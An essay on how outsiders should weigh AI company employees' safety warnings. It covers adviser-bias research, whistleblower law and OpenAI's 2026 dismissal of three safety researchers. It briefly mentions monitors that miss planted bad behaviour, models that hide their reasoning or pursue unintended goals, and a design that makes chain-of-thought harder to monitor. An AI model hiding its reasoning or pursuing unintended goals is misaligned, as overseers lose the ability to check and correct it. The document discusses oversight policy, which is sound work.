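The political scientist Randall Calvert argued in 1985 that a rational decision maker can have reason to favour a biased source over a neutral one, even if the biased source is no easier to consult and has no value in itself. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applies Calvert's model to foreign policy and explains that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to a proposal's dangers in a way that a neutral adviser's recommendation cannot.

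An employee who nearly always defends her company can be more useful to an outsider than a neutral person. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20% chance that a company's safeguards are inadequate, and will open an investigation only if she comes to think it more likely than not. She could consult a neutral person who gives the right answer 70% of the time, whatever the truth is. If he says the safeguards are inadequate, her estimate rises to 37%. If he says they are fine, it falls to about 10%. She won't investigate in either case, so his answer can't change her decision. A warning from the employee would raise the legislator's estimate to 71%, and she would investigate.

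But the employee's bias also keeps her from warning about most problems. In the original example, she warns about only 20 of the 200 companies with inadequate safeguards. A neutral evaluator who was right 90% of the time would catch 180 of the 200, but would also raise 80 false alarms. About 69% of his warnings would be correct, almost as high a share as hers. The argument for biased advisers is strongest when neutral ones know little. That may often be the case at frontier developers, because outsiders see so little, but it can change if evaluators get better access.

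Experiments on laypeople with conflicted advisers also support finding someone neutral. Robertson's *Biased advice* found that laypeople's performance depended more on whether they had an unbiased adviser than on anything else, and that they were poor judges of when they needed one.

An easier remedy is to have the employee declare her interest, such as owning shares. Robertson found that such disclosures can help where the gap in expertise is small but do harm where it is large, and the gap between an AI researcher and a legislator's aide is usually large. Disclosure may also hurt people whose conflicted adviser was giving good advice. *Conflicts of Interest* (2009) describes a 2005 experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore in which advisers with private information helped others estimate an unknown value and had an incentive to push the estimates up. The advisers gave more biased advice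 when the experimenters disclosed the conflict. Cain and his colleagues suggest that advisers felt disclosure gave them moral licence to exaggerate. These findings don't make secrecy better, but they do mean that an employee's disclosure of her equity is no reason to be less cautious about what she says.

### Do listeners reason this way?

Psychologists have tested whether people find speakers more credible when they argue against their own interest. In 1966, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams presented people with arguments for giving the courts more power or less, and attributed them to a criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal was very persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement, according to Rozenberg Quarterly's textbook chapter *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion*. A criminal would normally want weaker courts, so perhaps the listeners concluded that he must have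 had good reasons.

Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken examined that inference more closely in 1978. Wood's master's thesis, *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (1978), describes their experiment. Participants read about a small town whose main industry was threatening a river with its waste. The company could make major changes, which might get it into financial trouble, or gradual ones, which might permanently ruin the river. A lawyer running for mayor argued for the environmental side. Some participants learned about his past links to either industry or environmentalists. Some learned that his audience was either company workers or a mixture of environmentalists and business people who relied on tourism.

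People thought the lawyer with a background in environmentalism was sincere, but that his background had coloured his view of the facts, and he persuaded them less than the lawyer with industrial links did. The researchers called this a knowledge bias. A lawyer who told an environmentalist audience what it wanted to hear seemed insincere and was also less persuasive, which the researchers called a reporting bias.

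Both biases could affect Ruth. If she speaks at a company event with her manager in the front row, listeners should suspect a reporting bias, which they can reduce by talking to her in private. A private conversation won't remove a knowledge bias, which she might have developed over years of hearing mostly her colleagues' side. Daniel O'Keefe, quoted in LibreTexts' *Persuasive Strategies Related to the Source*, says that a sincere but uninformed speaker is as unreliable as an expert who misleads.

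Wood's own follow-up was less clear. In her main experiment, 288 female psychology students read interviews with a fictional student who argued for or against restricting pornography on campus, always taking the side the reader opposed. Some readers already knew that he was a strong supporter or opponent of free speech. When his argument went against his known outlook, they rated him as less biased and thought the facts had influenced him more.

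It is unclear whether the Jim who argued against expectation also changed more minds. The overall difference in persuasion was only marginally significant, and neither version of Jim was reliably more or less persuasive than one whose background readers didn't know. The thesis's results section gives the advantage to the Jim who argued as expected, but its discussion gives it to the other Jim, so one of these is presumably a slip. Wood notes that earlier experiments had not always produced the predicted effect either. The evidence that people see such speakers as less biased is therefore better than the evidence that such speakers are more persuasive.

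Her readers also remembered fewer of Jim's arguments when he surprised them. Wood suggests that once he seemed unbiased, they felt less need to study what he said. Eagly and Chaiken found the opposite in 1975, but they used topics closer to the students' own lives, such as the job market they would graduate into. Chaiken (1980) likewise found that people with more at stake pay more attention to the arguments, while others rely more on their impression of the speaker. An aide who is only mildly interested in AI may therefore be the most easily satisfied by a critic inside a company. He would be right to give her warning extra weight, but he should still ask to see the test results.

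### Against whose interest?

The argument so far assumes that employees avoid giving false warnings. That assumption may be wrong if staff warnings help sell the product, as critics of AI companies often suspect.

The worked example shows how much this would weaken a warning as evidence. The 71% figure assumed that an employee at a company with adequate safeguards had only a 1% chance of issuing a warning. If that chance were 5%, because warnings made the company sound powerful, a warning would mean only a 33% chance that the safeguards were inadequate. At 10%, the employee would be equally likely to warn in either case, and the outsider would learn nothing. At 20%, a warning should lower her estimate to 11%. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) describes a similar effect in politics, where negative information about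 a candidate can strengthen a voter's good opinion of him. Its model shows that this can be rational when the voter is suspicious of the source, though people often attribute it to motivated reasoning.

An outsider should check whom a warning harms before giving it the extra credit due to a statement against interest. The employee's interests may differ from the employer's, as these invented remarks by a safety researcher show.

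| Remark | Effect on her employer | Effect on her |
|---|---|---|
| "Our next model could do most scientists' jobs, so we need to be careful." | Impresses investors | Makes her team look important |
| "Our monitor misses a third of the bad behaviour we plant in tests." | Worries customers and regulators | Reflects badly on her team's work |
| "Management overruled the testers." | Invites an investigation | Puts her job at risk, but clears her team of blame |
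| "The danger I study is smaller than I used to think." | Reassures everyone | Weakens the case for her team's budget |

The remark about the monitor deserves the most extra trust, because it embarrasses both the company and the speaker and would be a strange thing to make up. The remark about scientists' jobs deserves no extra trust, so an outsider would have to judge it by the evidence on what the model can do.

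The remark about management is harder to judge. An employee who has lost an argument at work may enjoy making it, even though it harms her employer and so looks like a statement against interest. She may also hope to win respect from friends who share her fears, or to get her next job at an organisation that campaigns on AI safety. If she speaks anonymously, she also takes less risk with her current job. None of this makes her wrong, but it raises the chance that she would have said the same thing even if the testers had received a fair hearing.

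The last remark is reassuring and would suit the company, but it is more informative from someone whose career depends on the danger being taken seriously than from a sales manager. Outsiders who have learned to be impressed only by alarming statements from safety staff will tend to miss it. They should still ask whether she owns a lot of shares, because a large enough stake in the company could outweigh her interest in her team's budget.

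The same reasoning applies to Korbak's post, which mixed criticism of OpenAI with praise for its tolerance. Many contented employees would have written the praise anyway. The criticism was more informative, because he made it under his own name and it seems unlikely to have helped OpenAI sell anything. But his complaint about "much of what OpenAI does" was too vague to check, so readers could reasonably conclude that he was unhappy and yet learn very little about whether he was right to be.

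## Does working for an AI developer bias a person's judgement?

An employee who tells outsiders what she thinks can still mislead them if her job has changed her views. Miles Brundage cited bias as one of his reasons for leaving OpenAI in October 2024. He had worked there for more than six years, most recently advising executives and the board on whether the company and the world were ready for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can). In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he wrote, "I want to be less biased," and explained that it is hard to be impartial about an organisation when you work closely with its people every day. He had tried to be impartial, but was sure there had been some bias anyway.

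He also wanted others to see him as less biased. He thought they were right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake, and he had noticed that people often dismiss the industry's warnings about fast AI progress as hype. Resigning makes a person look less biased immediately, though the effect is smaller if they keep a lot of vested shares. Its effect on the bias itself, which can arise in several ways, is less clear.

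### How sincere people end up with convenient beliefs

Ruth can end up too confident in her company by discounting bad news only a little. Suppose she starts out thinking that the company's safeguards are as likely to be adequate as inadequate, and then sees ten test results. Five favour the safeguards and five count against them, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, so an impartial reader would finish at 50%, where she started. But Ruth can usually think of a flaw in a test that went badly, so she gives each bad result a ratio of only 1.5. She finishes 81% confident that the safeguards are adequate, even though she has taken account of every result.

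People seem to judge evidence less impartially when they have a side. In *Role Induced Bias in Court*, Engel and Glockner (2012) found that people distorted the evidence in favour of the option they preferred, mainly by playing down conflicting evidence, and did not correct for this.

Loyalty can have a similar effect even when no money is involved. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes a 1954 study in which Princeton and Dartmouth students watched a bad-tempered football game between their universities and counted the fouls. Students at each university counted fewer fouls by their own team than the other university's students did. Ruth has spent years with her colleagues, and some of them are probably her friends. When a journalist writes that the company's managers are reckless, she thinks of her own manager, who isn't, and she may give the article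 too little credit.

Standards can also shift a little at a time. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, describes this at Anthropic, which he joined in October 2024 and left nearly two years later. By his account, the company was at first unsure whether to do research on making AI more capable. Later it aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually it saw progress towards AI that improves itself as desirable. An employee who compares each step only with the one before may never see a change big enough to object to.

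A company might go through the same stages simply by learning from events, so this history doesn't prove that anyone's judgement went wrong. It would help to know whether each change followed new evidence about the risks or only a rival's release.

A workforce can look biased even if the job has changed nobody's mind. Suppose 500 researchers with the same evidence honestly estimate the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. A hundred say 5%, a hundred say 10%, and so on up to 25%, so the average is 15%. A company offers them all jobs. Those who said 25% refuse, and those who said 20% quit within a year. The average among the 300 who remain is 10%.

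Selection could also push estimates of the danger upwards, since people who think the risk is negligible rarely apply for safety jobs. It much more clearly affects beliefs about whether working at the company does good, because researchers who think it does more harm than good mostly don't take the job or don't keep it. If nearly all the safety staff agree that their presence does good, an outsider should therefore learn very little from their agreement.

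### What a role does in 40 minutes

These causes are hard to separate at a real company because people choose where they work. Research on lawyers has the same problem. Lawyers' predictions about their own cases tend to favour their clients, but they may have picked clients they already agreed with. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning people to sides at random.

Babcock and her colleagues had 98 business students negotiate in pairs over a lawsuit in which a plaintiff wanted $100,000 for a motorcycle accident. Both sides received the same 27 pages about the case. Each student first guessed what a judge who had the same pages had awarded, and earned a reward for a close guess. The pair then had half an hour to settle, and each side lost $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes they took. These sums counted towards the students' grades, so they had reasons to guess accurately and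 settle quickly.

Under the ordinary rules, the plaintiffs guessed on average about $22,000 more than the defendants, a large gap given that the judge actually awarded $30,560. About a third of these pairs failed to settle. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997), a review of this and related work, attributes the bias to people evaluating information selectively, as Ruth did with her ten test results.

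The bias can appear quickly. In a classroom exercise described in Spamann (2020), *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, 391 law students acted out a Supreme Court argument about insider trading, either arguing for the government, arguing for the defendant, or playing a judge. Afterwards they predicted who would win the real case. More than half of the students who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those who had argued against it. The proportion among those who played judges was in between.

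Most of the students had been in their roles for 40 minutes or less. One class had received its roles five days earlier, and its bias was, if anything, smaller. That class also had longer reading materials, so the comparison is weak, but it does not support the idea that bias simply grows with time.

Warning people about the bias doesn't seem to help. Spamann reminded some students that they had been advocates and should now answer as neutral observers, but the reminder had no detectable effect. In earlier experiments, Babcock and Loewenstein told negotiators about the bias, and the negotiators expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think they were immune. So an employee who says she is aware of the bias has not given outsiders much reason to think she has avoided it.

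Asking people to write down the weaknesses in their own case before guessing did work. Babcock and her colleagues had half of their students do this. Among those students, the average gap between plaintiffs and defendants fell to less than $5,000, and only one of the 23 pairs failed to settle. This was a small experiment, and some students may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. But the exercise takes little time, and an outsider can use it too. Before asking Ruth whether her company is careful, the aide could ask her for the best reasons to think that it isn't, and if she can't think of any, she probably hasn't looked for them.

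These students gave up very little by being fair. A researcher at an AI company may have her income, her friends and several years of work at stake, so her bias could well be stronger than theirs. But she also gets much better feedback, because she can see for herself when a model misbehaves.

The bigger difficulty in applying the experiments to safety staff is that their role may bias them in opposite directions. Ruth's job of looking for danger in a model is a bit like a prosecutor's, so it might make her too worried about the model, even while loyalty makes her too trusting of the people who run the company. If so, an outsider who adjusted everything she said toward more alarm would make her estimate of the model less accurate.

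### Auditors, drug trials and paid advisers

Auditors are a closer match, because the companies whose accounts they check also pay them. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors five invented accounting problems for which the rules had no clear answer. The researchers asked half to imagine that the company had hired them, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others.

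These auditors had good reason to be careful, because they had recently moved from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". Even so, merely imagining a different client had a modest effect on their judgements. Both groups rejected most of what the companies proposed, and when the auditors gave their own valuations, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

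Moore and his colleagues then tested whether people in such positions believe what they say. They recruited 112 people to play the buyer and seller of a company, and an agent for each. Each agent gave a public valuation, which the buyer and seller both saw, and a private one, which only the experimenters saw. Agents earned an extra $3 if their private valuation came within $3 million of an expert panel's figure of $14 million. The agents' roles biased their private valuations too, and the researchers concluded that the agents believed their own slanted assessments. The $3 bonus was a weak incentive to be objective, but the agents also had little reason to lie in private.

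An AI researcher is under more pressure than an auditor in some ways. An auditing firm has many clients, and its auditors generally can't own shares in the companies they audit, whereas Ruth has one employer and owns perhaps $2 million of its shares. Third-party evaluators are more like auditors, because they need access from a developer but not a salary.

The experiment also suggests that bias is likely to be greatest on problems where honest professionals could disagree, which Moore and his colleagues deliberately chose. OpenAI's choice of a risk tier is one such problem. A count of how often a model hides its reasoning leaves less room for bias, although somebody still has to decide what counts as hiding.

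A Cochrane review that pooled research on drug and device trials found that trials sponsored by manufacturers reached favourable results and conclusions more often than other trials. This could happen even if the doctors' judgement was unbiased, because a manufacturer can compare its drug with a weak rival, choose to measure the outcomes most likely to improve, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished.

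The review is therefore better evidence about a developer's published safety reports than about Ruth. She may have judged each test fairly while the company chose which tests to run and which results to publish. An outsider who wants to use her knowledge should ask her about tests missing from the report, although she may not be free to answer.

Making people declare these conflicts can increase their bias, as it did for advisers in the disclosure experiment described earlier. Besides moral licence, *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), the original paper on the experiment, gives a strategic reason. Advisers who expect listeners to discount their advice can exaggerate it to compensate. In the experiment, listeners generally discounted the advice too little. The same researchers examined both explanations further in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

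Later work is more mixed. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that in some experiments feedback, sanctions and social norms reduce the harm. But they argue that disclosure works best in laboratory games that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose, and is less useful in medicine, where bias is often unintentional. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, studied advisers who described the value of jars of coins and had reputations to protect. They suggest that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse, and may be unnecessary if advisers have to compete for clients.

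Of the research on conflicts of interest, these experiments probably apply least well to safety staff. Safety staff don't compete for clients as financial advisers do, although they care what other researchers think of them. The advisers in the experiments also had an incentive to push listeners towards a particular answer, and some exaggerated to do it. If Ruth sincerely overrates her company, she isn't exaggerating a lower private estimate. She can disclose her shares, but that tells the aide only that she may be biased, not by how much, and she doesn't know that either.

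### What Zarkesh noticed after leaving

Zarkesh joined Anthropic as a researcher and later led an internal research infrastructure team. He left partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. He still believes that the company selects for altruistic people and that its chief executive cares immensely about the world, but he thinks the altruism is part of the problem.

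If you think your company is more likely than its rivals to do good, you have a moral reason to keep it ahead. You also have a reason to keep thinking badly of the rivals, because otherwise you would have to ask why you are racing them. Zarkesh found that "becoming less cynical about other people means becoming less comfortable with your own actions". He believes this affects the institution as well as its staff, and has made Anthropic too hostile towards competitors and China, making cooperation harder.

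This would help explain how staff at several companies could each sincerely believe that their own company is the most careful. It also suggests that giving money away only partly removes the bias. An employee commenting on the post *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* had made a legally binding pledge to give half of their equity to charity and expected to donate most of the rest, but had not yet been able to sell any. A pledge like this removes much of the selfish interest in the share price. But someone who plans to fund good causes with their shares still has an unselfish reason to hope the price rises, and may trust that hope more easily because it is unselfish.

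Zarkesh writes that he didn't fully appreciate his own motivated reasoning (roughly, believing what one wants to believe) until he left Anthropic, even though he had been questioning the company's effect on the world while he worked there. This counts against insiders who want reform, because outsiders would expect a company's internal critics to be the least prone to it.

His account is only one person's. In the three months after he left, he had hundreds of conversations with people at other AI companies, people in AI safety and journalists, which may have corrected a bias or given him a new one. By then he also had a resignation to justify, as he had once had a job to justify.

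Zarkesh's letter is generous to Anthropic in places where a hostile writer would not be, so it seems unlikely that he is merely repeating other people's criticism of the company. He credits Anthropic with letting in embedded evaluators, delaying its next large training run and moving many researchers to safety work. He is suspicious of OpenAI too. He praises it for publishing figures on how well its models predict text, which could help companies agree on a pace of development, but notes that OpenAI may expect a pacing rule based on those figures to favour itself.

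### Outsiders have biases too

People outside AI companies also have interests that could bias them. Campaign groups have donors, commentators have audiences, and professors have published predictions they would rather not retract. Brundage thought that both academic and commercial incentives skewed the assessment of AI progress. A critic who has spent ten years calling AI companies reckless may discount a good test result just as Ruth discounts a bad one. Critics are also self-selected, since people who think AI companies do a lot of good seldom go to work for organisations that oppose them.

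Employees also have better evidence. Someone whose views change after she joins a company may have been influenced by her colleagues, but she may also have learned something. Brundage's account leaves both possibilities open. He had a strong sense that people find it easier to "feel the AGI" inside the industry, but he didn't know why, because he thought there was no large gap between the systems inside the companies and the ones the public could use. If he was right about the gap, the influence of colleagues may explain some of the difference. But that was in 2024, and the employees who spoke to Mills two years later were worried about models the public had never seen.

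A biased person with good information can easily be more accurate than an unbiased person with little. Suppose Ruth's estimates of a model's risk, on a scale from 0 to 100, are on average 8 points too low but otherwise vary by only about 3 points. She will typically miss by 8 or 9 points. An unbiased outsider who has to guess from public reports might typically miss by 20, so an aide who can consult only one of them should consult Ruth.

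The answer may change if he can consult more people. If 25 such outsiders make independent errors, those errors will largely cancel, and their average estimate will typically be off by only 4 points. The average estimate of 25 employees who share Ruth's bias will still be 8 points too low. In practice, outsiders read the same articles and may all lack the same crucial test result, so their errors will cancel less. But the example shows why agreement among a company's staff is less reassuring than it looks, and why consulting a few well-informed people elsewhere can help a lot.

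There seems to be no good survey comparing the risk estimates of researchers at AI companies with those of similar researchers elsewhere. Even if a survey found that the company researchers gave lower estimates, the difference could be due to bias, better information, or which people had taken the jobs. If both groups had the same evidence, a difference would show that somebody was wrong, but not who, as Spamann points out about his law students.

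Predictions that can be checked within a year would be easier to learn from. Employees and outsiders could both estimate, for example, how likely a company is to publish a promised safety report on time, or to postpone its next release if a test goes badly. After a few dozen such questions, it should be fairly clear whether the employees had been too trusting or the outsiders too suspicious.

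## What may employees say, and what happens to those who speak?

An employee can see the risks at her company clearly and still tell outsiders very little, because a contract forbids it or because she expects to lose her job if she speaks. Most of the well-known disputes over what employees may say have been at OpenAI, and the first to attract wide attention concerned former employees.

### Shares in exchange for silence

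Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting the course of AI at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024. The company asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise it, and those who refused could lose their vested shares. Kokotajlo refused, putting nearly $2 million at risk (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). He has said this was about 85% of his family's net worth.

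Under OpenAI's terms, former employees could lose their vested shares, which people normally keep whatever they do, if they ever criticised the company. The agreement also barred signatories from revealing that it existed, as Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that May. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether a former employee who never criticised OpenAI was content or had signed a promise he wasn't allowed to mention.

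OpenAI backed down within days of the report. It said it had never cancelled anyone's vested shares and never would. It also removed the terms from its exit papers and released most former employees from their promises. Kokotajlo may have lost nothing in the end, but what matters for judging his sincerity is that he expected to lose the money when he refused.

Anthropic had a similar but smaller problem. In July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of the company's severance agreements had included non-disparagement terms. He said that Anthropic was removing the terms, that anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to say so, and that the company would not enforce the terms against people who wanted to raise safety concerns.

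Neither company released anyone from confidentiality duties, so former employees still couldn't publish documents to support their criticism.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that whistleblower laws were little help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They wanted anonymous channels to boards, regulators and independent experts. They also wanted companies not to punish people who published confidential information about risks after those channels had failed. This last request is a lot to ask of an employer, because each employee would in effect decide when the channels had failed.

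### What the companies promise

OpenAI published a Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024. It gives employees several ways to report problems inside the company, including an anonymous hotline, forbids retaliation, and confirms that they may go to government agencies. Anthropic added similar promises to its Responsible Scaling Policy the same month. Its staff could anonymously report breaches of the policy, and reports about the officer in charge could go to the board. Anthropic also promised that non-disparagement clauses would not stop anyone from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause existed.

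These policies work fairly well for an employee who thinks her company has broken its own rules and wants to tell someone senior. They are less useful to an employee who wants to publish a confidential finding, which neither policy allows. A promise not to retaliate also does very little to resolve a dispute over why an employee lost her job.

Safety staff often need to talk to outside researchers to do their work, so the rules on doing so matter a great deal to them. Anthropic set a fairly clear rule in October 2026, when it agreed to let people from the evaluator METR work inside the company. Employees were expected to share information with them, except in categories that Anthropic thought too likely to leak, such as model architectures (the internal designs of the models). OpenAI's rules on talking to outside researchers were much less clear, at least to three people who lost their jobs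 over them.

### Whom the law protects

OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in California, where a law called SB 53 has protected some AI whistleblowers since January 2026. It covers employees whose job at a frontier developer is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Ruth would qualify, but an engineer who happened to notice a problem while building a product might not.

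Ruth must have reasonable cause to believe either that her company has broken SB 53, for example by ignoring the safety framework that the law makes it publish, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Sayidali and colleagues point out that "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

The employee is protected if she tells the state attorney general, a federal authority, her manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. This list does not include journalists, outside research groups, or the general public. Large developers must also give her an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on what they are doing about her report.

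If the company punishes her anyway, she can sue. Once she has shown that her warning contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have done the same without the warning. To do that, it would have to give a judge the reasons it had kept from everyone else.

The United States has no general federal whistleblower law for private employees like Ruth. Federal statutes protect reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws protect only reports of lawbreaking, although Sayidali and colleagues note that New York is an exception. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. Courts have applied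 that phrase for decades in cases about government employees, and have not required the danger to be catastrophic.

The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors and give them six years to bring a claim, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It would also stop companies from using contracts to force these disputes into private arbitration, where outsiders rarely learn what happened. Unlike the securities fraud programme, it would not reward people for reporting.

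Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, a fast procedure that a single senator can block, but the bill was still pending on 5 November. In June, he and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of Congress were still trying to add other measures to the defence bill in November. If neither version passes before this Congress ends in early January, the sponsors will have to start again.

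The European Union relies on its general whistleblower directive, which since August 2026 has applied expressly to breaches of the EU's AI Act. The directive covers anyone who learned of a breach through work, including former employees, contractors and job applicants. They can report it within the company or to the authorities, and the EU's AI Office has run an anonymous reporting channel since November 2025. They can also go public in some cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the public faces imminent danger.

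The directive covers only breaches, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. A company that neglects such a risk may be breaking the law, so an employee can report many dangers as breaches. This may not help a researcher in San Francisco much, because her protection against dismissal would have to come from the national law of a member state.

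### Warnings that fall outside the law

Suppose Ruth takes each of the following warnings to a government official. The answers are only estimates, because courts have had little chance to interpret SB 53 and the federal bill is not yet law.

| Ruth's warning | Protected by SB 53? | Protected by the federal bill? |
|---|---|---|
| "We skipped a test that our published framework requires." | Yes, because this breaks SB 53 | Probably, if the test concerned a specific danger |
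| "This model could help someone kill hundreds of people, and our safeguards don't stop it." | Yes | Yes |
| "Our chatbot is making some users' delusions worse." | Probably not, because no single incident would be large enough | Probably |
| "Our next design will make it harder to see what models are thinking." | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| "The whole industry is moving too fast." | No | Probably not, because it names no specific danger |

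If Ruth posted the same warnings on social media, SB 53 would protect none of them.

The warning about the next design shows the difficulty best. Building a model that is harder to monitor is legal. Any harm would come from a later model whose misbehaviour nobody notices, and a court could easily find that too remote to be "specific". But a warning is more useful at the design stage than after the model exists, because the company can still choose another design. The law protects Ruth better once the danger is concrete, though by then there is less time to act.

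There is a good reason to limit legal protection, though. A law that protected everyone who said the industry was moving too fast would cover more than a thousand people who signed the July petition for "pacing the frontier". A company that dismissed any of them, even for an unrelated reason, might have to defend the decision in court. Legislators could avoid this by protecting early warnings only when an employee makes them privately to a regulator, who can judge whether they deserve attention.

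In the meantime, much of what safety staff say in public depends on their employer's tolerance, for which Korbak had publicly praised OpenAI.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Some accounts also date the dismissals to 1 October, but they may have happened a day or so earlier. OpenAI did not name the researchers at first, but people familiar with the matter identified them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, according to Mint's *OpenAI fires 3 AI safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential company information*.

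All three worked near the centre of OpenAI's safety effort. Korbak had co-written its safety strategy and was trying to find out why the reasoning of its newest models had become harder to monitor. He was also the technical contact for METR during the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni, a founding member of the evaluator Apollo Research, tested whether models pursued goals their developers didn't intend, and also worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute before returning in 2025 to OpenAI, where she helped run the work on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use). She had also coined the term "pacing", which the July petition made popular.

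On 8 October they published a letter to the OpenAI bodies that oversee safety, and each described the dismissal on X. All three denied wrongdoing.

| | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the rules for the investigation while it was under way |
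| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, with a hint that he had leaked company secrets | He never shared secrets, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive within minutes |

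Korbak said nobody gave him details or put anything in writing, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He also said a guard took his badge and walked him out of the building (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote less about their own cases than one might expect. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company, avoid changes that would make its models harder to monitor, and write clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety groups. They also warned of a chilling effect, in which people withhold lawful speech because they fear punishment. They argued that if behaviour that was normal in September was a reason for dismissal in October, the remaining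 staff would have to guess what was allowed.

OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement that Financial Express printed in full. They agreed that models should stay monitorable and said they were about to sign contracts with outside evaluators. But they stood by the dismissals, saying an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They would not describe the breach, saying OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private, and they denied that anyone had lost a job for raising concerns. OpenAI also told reporters that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

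### The leak investigation

Later in October the Wall Street Journal published a fuller account, which the Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. It made the dismissals look less arbitrary, though not necessarily fair.

The dispute began with the design of OpenAI's models. Safety staff read a model's chain of thought to see what it is trying to do. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passes information from later layers back to earlier ones, so that it can do more thinking before it writes anything down. This appears to make a model more capable, but it also leaves people less to read. OpenAI acknowledged in its documentation that Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied to critics that Astra's computation was at most about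 twice as deep as that of GPT-4, a model from 2023, but the critics were more worried about where the technique would lead.

Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal in the summer for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel whose members included Pachocki. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says OpenAI gave him permission to speak to Greenblatt, and that he then sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets. Korbak was also in touch with Greenblatt, because METR had hired Greenblatt to help with the Hugging Face investigation. The two messaged each other on OpenAI's internal system and the private messaging app Signal.

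On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported on the new technique in Astra. Within weeks OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of the three had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI called each of the three to a separate meeting at 2 p.m. and dismissed them.

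Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI's leaders cited the disappearing messages. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason. She also said OpenAI did not object to Wang's access to the executive's email in itself, so it is unclear what Wang had done wrong. All three researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies being the source for The Information.

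### Weighing the two accounts

Before the Journal's fuller report, the strongest evidence against OpenAI was that three people had lost their jobs at the same time for what seemed to be three different reasons. Wiblin thought this made the reasons look like pretexts. The leak investigation offers another explanation, since investigators looking for one leak may find several unrelated breaches, and a company may act on all of them together.

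The dismissals also came two days after The New York Times reported that OpenAI staff had warned executives about weak security and monitoring. If the phone checks took place a week before the dismissals, the article can't have prompted the investigation, although the timing of the dismissals might suggest retaliation.

Some other facts favour OpenAI. The three say that 394 of its employees signed the July petition, and nobody has reported that the company dismissed the rest. OpenAI also had reason to worry about security. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that a few weeks earlier the authorities had arrested a man for allegedly bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms.

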